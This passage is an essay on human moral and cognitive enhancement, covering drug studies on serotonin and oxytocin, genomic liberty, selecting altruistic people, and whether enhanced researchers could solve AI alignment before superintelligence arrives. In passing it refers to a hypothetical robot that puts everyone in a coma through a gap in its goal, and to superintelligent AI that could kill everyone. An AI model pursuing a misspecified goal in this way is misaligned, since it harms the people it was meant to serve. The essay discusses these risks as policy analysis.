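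A more recent experiment, *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*, found that volunteers on citalopram cooperated more often in a prisoner's dilemma, as the researchers had predicted. But in *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers*, Cerit, Schuur and colleagues (2015) gave 47 volunteers six days of either a placebo or tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin. Tryptophan had no significant overall effect in the ultimatum game, and the difference they did observe was in the unexpected direction.

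Serotonin's effect also seems to depend on the person. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* describes a trial with 73 volunteers in which researchers lowered tryptophan and asked participants to imagine situations of unjust harm. The most empathic people felt more guilt, while people with more psychopathic traits felt more annoyance. A project that tested such a treatment on kind volunteers could easily misjudge its effect on dangerous people.

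### Oxytocin and one's own group

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and social bonding, was once reputed to make people trusting and kind. De Dreu and colleagues reported more complicated effects in *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (2010). In three experiments, men took either oxytocin or a placebo by nasal spray and then made choices about money that affected themselves, their own group and a rival group.

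In one experiment, each man could keep his money, put it in a pool that benefited his own group, or put it in one that also took money from a rival group. Oxytocin increased giving to the first pool but not to the second. In other games, it made men more likely to act against the rival group when that group could threaten their own. De Dreu and colleagues concluded that oxytocin encourages people to help and defend their own group, but not to attack others without provocation.

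*Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, increases both parochial and universal altruism* (Israel and colleagues, 2012) reported that oxytocin made people in a game more generous towards a wider collective as well as towards their smaller group. Doubts about this line of research have since grown. *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (Declerck and colleagues, 2020) tested 677 people and found no overall effect of oxytocin on trust, although a famous earlier experiment had reported one. The replication didn't test favouritism between groups, but its result is a reason to be cautious about smaller studies of the same spray.

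Even if every result were solid, it would be hard to say which drug had made anyone more moral.

| Choice in the experiment | Response linked to the drug | Why it might be better | Why it might be worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one person to save five | Refuse | The one person is innocent | Four more people die |
| Accept or reject an unfair offer | Accept | Nobody loses money | Unfairness goes unpunished |
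| Take money for giving shocks | Refuse more often | Less pain | Some good acts, such as surgery, require hurting people |
| Cooperate or cheat | Cooperate | Both players can gain | A cheat can exploit it |
| Keep money or give it to one's group | Give | It is generous | Outsiders get nothing |

The findings in the first two rows are especially awkward for anyone trying to promote both compassion and justice. A drug that makes people less willing to hurt others also seems to make them less willing to punish unfairness, which is one way of enforcing justice. Philosophers who judge acts by their consequences would say the drug worsened people's answers about the train, while those who believe in strict rights would say it improved them.

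Harris and his colleague Sarah Chan argued that serotonin might therefore make people morally worse, and asked whether Schuringa would have tackled the bomber if he had been more averse to hurting people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence came from imaginary dilemmas about harming the innocent, on which people disagree, whereas almost everyone thinks Schuringa was right. The other passengers held back because they were frightened, not because they thought it wrong to stop the bomber.

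In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow objects to calling any of these effects moral enhancement. Drugs can influence feelings and behaviour in ways people like, but so can alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana, and hardly anyone thinks that being a friendly drunk makes someone a better person. Calling the change a moral improvement requires a prior theory of what acting morally is. The objection is stronger for genetic changes, because a volunteer recovers from a dose of citalopram within days, while a child who inherits a stronger aversion to harm has it for life, in situations no experimenter has tested.

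### Parents, states and the right to choose

If people can't agree on the best character, they might still agree on who should decide. Savulescu's earlier answer was the principle of procreative beneficence, introduced in 2001. It holds that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one they expect, given what they know, to have the best life. By "should", he meant that parents have a good moral reason to do this, and that others may try to persuade them but not force them.

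Procreative beneficence is awkward to combine with compulsory moral enhancement. Parents who follow it consider the child's own life, so they have reason to favour generosity only as far as it benefits the child. A little ruthlessness might help a child to succeed. Persson and Savulescu's argument, by contrast, is about protecting everyone else. Parents could all do their best for their own children and still produce a more dangerous generation.

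Benson-Tilsen makes a political proposal instead in *The principle of genomic liberty*. Parents would have a right to choose their children's genomes, and the state would mostly have to stay out of it, as it does with speech. The principle doesn't imply that every choice is a good one. It allows the law to restrict six kinds of choice:

- choices that are clearly very unsafe
- choices that remove a core part of human nature, such as empathy or conscience
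- choices that would do extreme harm to other citizens
- the use of someone's DNA without consent
- choices by parents who are severely unable to judge
- choices that would leave a child permanently unable to communicate her state of mind.

These exceptions set limits on character but don't define good character. For example, Benson-Tilsen thinks the law could forbid parents to create a child who is one in a billion for disagreeableness (about six standard deviations from the mean) and one in 600 for lack of conscientiousness (about three), because such a child might well be an extreme psychopath. But he would allow a child who is one in 40 (about two) and one in six (about one) on the same traits, because any harm to others would not be clear, likely or large enough to justify a ban. He thinks parents might face this choice, since that personality might go with creative genius. Most of the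 hard cases would fall between those two examples.

He also gives parents a very strong right not to alter their children, which directly contradicts compulsory moral enhancement. He defends this right as a political compromise, since some people have religious objections to the technology and would never accept it if they thought the state might force it on them. The compromise leaves the danger in place if Persson and Savulescu are right about it, but it is a sensible protection if a government's idea of virtue is the bigger danger.

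Some critics worry more about the parents. One imagines a girl whose very conservative parents raise her intelligence but also give her genes for conformity and social anxiety, so that she will keep the family's values. She might grow up to approve of what they did, but her approval would be poor evidence that they were right, because they chose genes that made it likely. The critic would let parents select for traits such as kindness and bravery, which help in almost any life, but not for traits meant to determine what the child will value.

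Benson-Tilsen relies on enhanced children growing up and telling everyone whether their parents chose well, so he would let the law forbid creating a child so obedient that she could never speak without permission. The conformist girl is a harder case, since she can speak but may be too anxious to complain. He replies that some children with such genes will turn out rebellious by chance and will complain, and that clinics should refuse to offer extreme obedience. He adds that parents already shape their children's characters, and that leaving character to chance isn't neutral either, because evolution didn't select for the child's interests.

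How worried we should be depends on the method. If a polygenic score explained 2% of the variance in conformity, the formula for choosing among embryos implies that picking the highest-scoring of ten would raise the trait by only about 0.15 standard deviations. But ten standard deviations of selection on the same score would raise it by about 1.4, making nearly 30% of the resulting children more conformist than all but one in 40 people today. Technology that could produce very large gains in intelligence could therefore also give parents, or a government, real influence over character.

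A government would be worse than parents in one respect. Families have different ideas of a good child, so their mistakes would differ. A dictatorship could give a whole generation the same loyalty and teach it the same doctrine at school. Genomic liberty forbids this, but a dictator could ignore the principle.

### Enhancing people who are already good

In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares would instead start with visibly altruistic people and enhance their intelligence, without trying to improve their motives.

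This works best for methods that enhance adults, because adults have a record of how they behave, but Benson-Tilsen expects smaller gains from those methods. An embryo has no record, so a germline project could choose only the embryo's parents. Suppose both parents are two standard deviations above average in generosity and the trait has a heritability of 30%, about the figure that one study gave for adults' donations to charity. If only genes passed the trait on, their children would on average be 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, and about 27% of them would be less generous than the average person. A clone of an equally generous adult would have the same expected score. Good parents also teach by example, but a project that counts on this is relying on upbringing as well as genes.

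A project that chooses adults gives people who want power a reason to look generous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants want power, and half of them pass the project's tests, while only a fifth of the other 900 do. The project would accept 50 people who want power and 180 who don't, so the share who want power would rise from 10% of applicants to about 22% of those accepted. It would be better to judge candidates by what they did before anyone knew altruism would be rewarded, such as caring for a sick relative for years or reporting a profitable fraud at their own expense.

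Benson-Tilsen doesn't think advocates of enhancement should count on choosing who gets it. He considers restricted access largely infeasible and ethically very fraught. Parents already use embryo screening to reduce their children's risk of disease, so the public has a strong interest in fair access to whatever the technology becomes. A group that kept large gains in intelligence for people it considered virtuous would also cause serious conflict and justified anger. He tries to defend enhancement on the assumption that it will be open to everyone, partly because this is a harder test for the claim that it reduces the risk from AI. He doesn't say, however, that inventors must share a method as soon as they discover it.

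The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a project can choose its staff without controlling who receives enhancement. Even if the technology were available to everyone, a laboratory could hire only enhanced adults who had shown good character. This would protect the laboratory's own work, but the enhanced people it turned down could still work for a less careful competitor.

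Picking people to enhance is a way of specifying a goal by example. Whoever does the picking decides that future power should be in the hands of people like the one chosen. This has a large advantage over writing the goal down. The makers of the coma robot forgot to mention that people want to be awake, but anyone who chose a decent nurse for enhancement wouldn't have to mention it, because she already knows that and cares about it. Picking one person out of a million takes only as much information as the answers to about 20 yes-or-no questions. The rest of the specification comes with the person, including parts that nobody has ever put into words.

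Developers also train AIs on examples of what good people do, but a network may learn to produce the same behaviour for different reasons. A project that enhances a good person starts with the brain that produced her behaviour, including whatever made her kind, even if nobody understands what that is. Enhancement might still change it later.

The disadvantage of using a good person as the example is that the project would get her prejudices and blind spots too. The project also can't select for a virtue that no candidate has, such as being fair to everyone while holding enormous power, which hardly anyone has had the chance to show. Selectors who agree to choose someone good may still disagree about whom to choose. One may admire a doctor who gives half her income to strangers, while another thinks she has neglected her children. Choosing a group of people with different moral outlooks would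 make the project depend less on any one selector's taste, though the selectors would still have to decide which outlooks to leave out.

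## Enhanced people as researchers on AI alignment

Most people who now recommend enhancement on safety grounds want enhanced people to work out how to build superintelligent AI safely. To do this, the enhanced people would mainly need to be able to tell a real solution to alignment from one that only looks right.

### Why ordinary researchers may not be good enough

Benson-Tilsen came to favour this plan after working on alignment himself. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute trying to work out how to keep AI from destroying humanity. He concluded that he wasn't clever enough to do it, and that probably nobody alive was.

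In most sciences, poor judgement does limited harm because experiments eventually expose mistakes. Scientists often cling to a favourite theory until the evidence against it is overwhelming. An alchemist who did this wasted his own time, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that a similar mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone. They want researchers who can find the right answer from very little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity long before satellite clocks showed its effects. Such researchers would still make many mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident.

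Many AI researchers would rather have AI do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best humans can't would itself be dangerous. Its developers also couldn't train it directly for the job, because they have no correct answers to compare its work against, and they couldn't check its proposals.

Alignment proposals from enhanced people would also be hard to check. If ordinary people can't recognise a good proposal, they can't tell whether an enhanced researcher has found one. They would have to rely on her motives, which they have some reason to trust if she inherited them, and on her record with other problems. Suppose she approved 300 plans for difficult engineering projects and every one worked. If 1% of the plans she approved were going to fail, she would have a run like that only about 5% of the time, so her true failure rate is probably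 below 1%. But that record would come from problems where people could see the result and try again, and nobody would know whether her judgement was equally good about the first superintelligence.

### Handing on the choice of a goal

If enhanced people help prepare for a superintelligent AI, someone still has to decide what the AI should aim at. The plan gives that decision to people who are better equipped to make it, which may or may not count as progress.

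Greater intelligence should help most with the technical side of alignment, which is working out how to build a machine that reliably pursues the aim its designers intended. People with very different values can agree on whether a method achieves this. Cleverer researchers should also be better at finding gaps in a proposed goal, such as the one that let the robot put everyone in a coma.

It is less clear that intelligence helps with choosing the goal. Suppose two people disagree about how much an AI should care about fish. If they disagree because they have different beliefs about what fish can feel, a brilliant researcher might settle the matter. But if they agree on all the facts and still disagree, the researcher may have no better way to decide than to consult her own values. Those will have been shaped by her genes, her upbringing, and the choices of whoever decided to enhance her.

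Letting enhanced researchers choose the AI's goal is progress where they know more and want what everyone else wants, but where people want different things, it mostly changes who decides. Similarly, a patient makes progress by letting a doctor choose his medicine, because they both want him to recover and the doctor knows more. He can't leave the doctor to decide in the same way whether another year of life is worth a painful treatment, because the answer depends on what he cares about.

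Society could therefore divide the job, with the researchers developing a method for giving an AI a goal and a wider public choosing the goal. The researchers would still have a lot of influence, because they would have to explain the options and interpret the public's answers. They might also recommend a form of indirect normativity, in which the AI works out what people would want after long reflection. But someone would still have to decide whose wishes count and what to do when they conflict.

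Leaving the alignment problem to enhanced researchers can also allow more time to solve it, provided nobody builds a superintelligence while they work. The extra time will help little if these researchers in turn create still cleverer successors and leave the problem to them.

### Why enhancement might lower the risk

Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, so most enhanced people would not work on alignment. Whether enhancement makes the world safer depends on what all of them do. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), written under the name tsvibt, he argues that they would probably reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

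His main reason is that good results usually require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, he thinks it is much easier to build an AI that kills everyone than one that benefits humanity. People who just want a powerful AI can also try many times and learn from each failure, whereas people who want a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt. They have to work out more in advance, so extra intelligence should help them more.

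Persson and Savulescu started from a similar premise, that it is easier to do harm than good, and concluded that cognitive enhancement is dangerous until people also have better motives. The two conclusions differ partly because they suit different situations. More intelligence may mainly help to prevent a disaster that ordinary people can already cause, but it could make possible one that they can't yet cause.

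Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building AI. Companies justify the risk by promising cures for diseases and abundance, but these promises would be less persuasive if millions of brilliant people were already providing both. A richer society would also have more money and attention for watching AI developers. If everyone had access to enhancement, the majority who opposed dangerous research would become better at restraining the minority who pursued it.

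He even thinks it might help to have smarter people building AI, because they would find it harder to ignore the danger. Most people would recoil from a needle just used on someone with HIV, even though they can't see the virus, because they understand infection well enough to be afraid. Developers who understood superintelligence equally well might feel the same about their work. If many obviously more able people agreed that building it was deadly, it would be hard to dismiss them as ignorant.

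Competition weakens this last argument. A developer who fully understands the danger may still carry on because he expects a less careful rival to take his place if he stops. The argument about abundance has a similar weakness, since some people want AI for money or power, and enhanced people working on cures would not satisfy them.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument starts from the premise that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. He says this isn't really a proof.

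The argument comes from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which aims to correct status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. As one example, the paper cites a survey of Californian electricity customers who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60% preferred to keep it and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58% preferred their own service and only 6% chose the more reliable one.

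The reversal test applies to people who think that changing some quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. They should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present value is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few values have this property, so they should explain why the present one does. If they can't, they may have status quo bias.

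The reversal test works well for Bostrom and Ord's question of whether the long-term effects of cognitive enhancement would be good overall, because almost everyone agrees that lowering intelligence would be bad overall. Benson-Tilsen asks only about the risk from AI, and for that question his first step is open to dispute. If everyone's IQ fell by 15 points, the number of people above 145 would fall to about 1/43 of its current level, assuming a normal distribution. AI research would slow enormously, but alignment research and government would also suffer, so the overall effect on AI risk is unclear. Someone could reasonably think the risk would fall and still oppose the change because it would leave more people sick and poor. That person isn't claiming that the present level of intelligence is the safest, so the reversal test doesn't require them to explain why it would be.

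Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because the best value is more likely to lie somewhere within a wide range. Even if ten extra IQ points made the world safer, the 105 that Benson-Tilsen hopes for might go past the safest level.

A third problem is that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects arguments against his own view, Benson-Tilsen says that a rapid change in ability could disrupt whatever control society has over dangerous technology. He recognises that this answers the reversal test by giving a reason to think the status quo is best.

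Bostrom and Ord anticipated a general form of this objection and answered it with a second thought experiment. Poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, so people use a permanent gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will gradually become cleverer than they have ever been. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that it would also have been good to enhance people who had never been poisoned.

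The example is persuasive about ordinary disruptions, such as rewriting school curricula, because society goes through them once and keeps the benefits. It is much less persuasive if the change could help someone build a deadly superintelligence before institutions have adjusted, because no one would survive to benefit.

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that opponents of enhancement can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they believed.

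### Why enhancement might raise the risk

The strongest worry in *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that greater intelligence would speed up AI research more than it would speed up efforts to control AI. AI research depends heavily on new ideas, while regulation depends more on explaining the danger, negotiating agreements and giving people time to change their minds. Most of the people who need persuading would be unenhanced, so persuading them would take about as long as it does now.

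The essay distinguishes two kinds of AI research. "Red" research applies ideas that already work on a huge scale. It needs data centres, which governments can find by their size and electricity use. "Blue" research looks for fundamentally new ideas and requires only ordinary computers and conversation. Enhancement would probably speed up blue research more than red, and governments would have much more trouble stopping blue research. A halt that worked well at first could become harder to enforce as brilliant people discovered how to build dangerous AI with less equipment.

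Extra intelligence might also help alignment research less than it helps other AI research. AI developers can run many experiments, see quickly what works and combine each other's improvements. Alignment researchers can't study a superintelligence yet because none exists, and much of their progress comes from learning why proposed solutions fail. They need patience and the humility to look for flaws in their own ideas, and people with a high IQ don't necessarily have either.

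If enhancement speeds up alignment research and AI development equally, it doesn't help solve alignment before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose that at present speeds dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. Doubling both speeds would bring them to 10 and 20 years, so dangerous AI would still come first, and sooner. Enhancement has to help alignment more than it helps AI development. It could do so if ordinary people could never solve alignment however long they tried, which is essentially what Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen believe.

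The amount of enhancement may therefore matter a lot. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that alignment would gain most from a few extremely clever people, while AI development could also use many moderately clever ones. If IQ is normally distributed, raising a whole generation's IQ by five points would put about 25,000 more people in every million above 130, but only about one more above 175. Modest enhancement on a large scale could thus give AI companies many new recruits for each additional person who might solve alignment.

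In an EA Forum discussion of enhancement, *New cause area* (2026), one participant claimed that removing lead from the environment raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. That would be an excellent use of money for other reasons, but it would mostly help people who are far from the top of the ability range. Benson-Tilsen approved of lead removal and replied that he especially wants more people of very high ability.

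It is also uncertain whether enhanced people would choose to work on alignment. Critics of enhancement point out that hardly any of the world's most intelligent people work on AI risk. Ten years ago they might not have heard of the danger, but that explanation is much weaker now.

Most of them don't build AI either, so the important comparison is between those who join AI companies and those who work on safety. Companies offer money and status, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* observes that AI research has continued to attract people despite many warnings. Enhanced children would grow up with the same warnings and incentives. Companies might even work faster if they feared that enhanced people would overtake or stop them.

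Benson-Tilsen replies that if society steers so many gifted people towards dangerous work, someone should fix society, and that doing so is hard enough to require more intelligence. He also sometimes doubts the sincerity of critics who raise the problem without trying to solve it. The second reply is weak, because people can point out a problem without devoting their lives to it. The first may be true, but it could equally be a reason to change the incentives before creating more people who will respond to them.

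### How long it would take

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this difficulty by requiring a halt to AI development first. They think many researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, even after enhancement worked.

Beren Millidge estimates that the biotechnology for human enhancement will take 15 to 30 years to reach wide use. The enhanced children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, since even most geniuses made their first major contributions in their twenties. He adds some time for them to solve problems and arrives at a total of 40 to 50 years.

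Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about the first stage. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years. He acknowledges that the children would still have to grow up and that adoption would be slow at first. The table counts from 2026, assumes this funding starts immediately, and allows ten years for research.

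| Estimate | Method ready | First enhanced people reach 20 | Ten years of research complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen, with ample funding | 2031–2036 | 2051–2056 | 2061–2066 |
| Millidge | 2041–2056 | 2061–2076 | 2071–2086 |

Even these dates might be too early. One commenter thought a first, lightly modified generation would have to grow up safely before anyone tried larger changes, and guessed that gains of 20 or 30 IQ points were about 50 years away.

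Forecasts of AI vary even more. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If this continued for five years, an AI that can now do one day's work on its own could do about 40 years' work by 2031. The trend may well end before then, but 2031 is the earliest date in the table for having the biotechnology at all. In July 2026, Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, gave October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system, when a child conceived today would be five.

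The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction. Multiplying 80% by one half gives a rough 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and so about a 60% chance that it would not yet exist when Benson-Tilsen's first researchers were nearly grown up. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

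Enhanced researchers might arrive in time without a halt if the later forecasts are right, but if the earlier ones are right, a halt would have to last about 30 years even on Benson-Tilsen's optimistic schedule. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), but the extra year or two he wanted would make almost no difference to this plan.

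The forecasts are also awkward for defenders of enhancement. Enhanced people are most likely to arrive before superintelligence if building superintelligence requires major new ideas, and in that case they might be the ones who come up with those ideas.

### What a shorter wait is worth

Benson-Tilsen accepts that a pause in AI development is the top priority, but he argues in *New cause area* that people would still need a lasting way out of the danger, because a pause might not hold forever. He therefore wants enhancement to start early so that a pause isn't wasted, and he thinks this is worthwhile even if AI will probably arrive first.

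Suppose enhanced people could make the world safe 40 years from now instead of 50. Starting early would then help only if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during those ten years. If the chance of its arriving is the same every year, call it h, the benefit is

reduction in risk = (1 − h)<sup>40</sup> − (1 − h)<sup>50</sup>.

If AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, it is more likely than not to arrive within 14 years, but the reduction is still about 5 percentage points. With a 10% chance each year, the reduction is about 1 point, close to Benson-Tilsen's rough figure. With a 20% chance, it is about a hundredth of a point.

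A halt would make the earlier start more valuable. If it reduced the yearly chance from 10% to 1%, the benefit would rise from 1 point to more than 6. All these figures assume that AI would be fatal if it came first and that enhanced people would certainly remove the danger. If they had a one-in-five chance of doing so, the benefit would be a fifth as large. Any harm from faster AI research would reduce the benefit further.

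Even one percentage point off the risk of extinction would be worth a great deal, so this is a reasonable case for spending some money on enhancement, but it doesn't show that enhancement is the best use of that money. A 30-year halt would also give ordinary researchers 30 years to work on alignment, and spending on the halt itself might make it last longer. For this reason, a commenter on *New cause area* regarded enhancement as a secondary strategy, a hedge that deserves part of a larger budget. He would prefer to create a safe AI first and use it to develop enhancement more quickly and safely. This order makes sense only if unenhanced researchers can solve alignment, which Benson-Tilsen doubts.

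### Enhancing adults instead

Methods for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. They appear to offer smaller gains, but preparation may not need very large ones. An adult already four standard deviations above the mean who gained another two would be at a level that about one person in a billion reaches naturally, and might also have years of experience in alignment.

This assumes that a treatment would help someone exceptional as much as anyone else. It might work mostly by correcting ordinary weaknesses that she doesn't have, or it might damage whatever makes her exceptional. Researchers would probably have to test it on many other people before risking it on her.

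Finding a treatment that worked could also take decades. Geneticists can learn from natural differences among millions of people, but nobody has comparable data on ways to make adults more intelligent. Each attempt might require months or years of follow-up, and repeated IQ tests would be hard to interpret because people improve with practice. Animal studies could help show whether a treatment was safe, but not whether it made people better at philosophy or mathematics.

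Benson-Tilsen agrees that brain implants or drugs that act on the brain's signalling molecules could in theory be much faster than genetic methods. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI designed for biotechnology might speed up the work. A halt would then have to distinguish such systems from the general ones it was meant to stop. If a strong method for adults appeared within ten years, the first enhanced researchers could start work in the 2030s, about two decades before the first children in the most optimistic row of the table reached 20.
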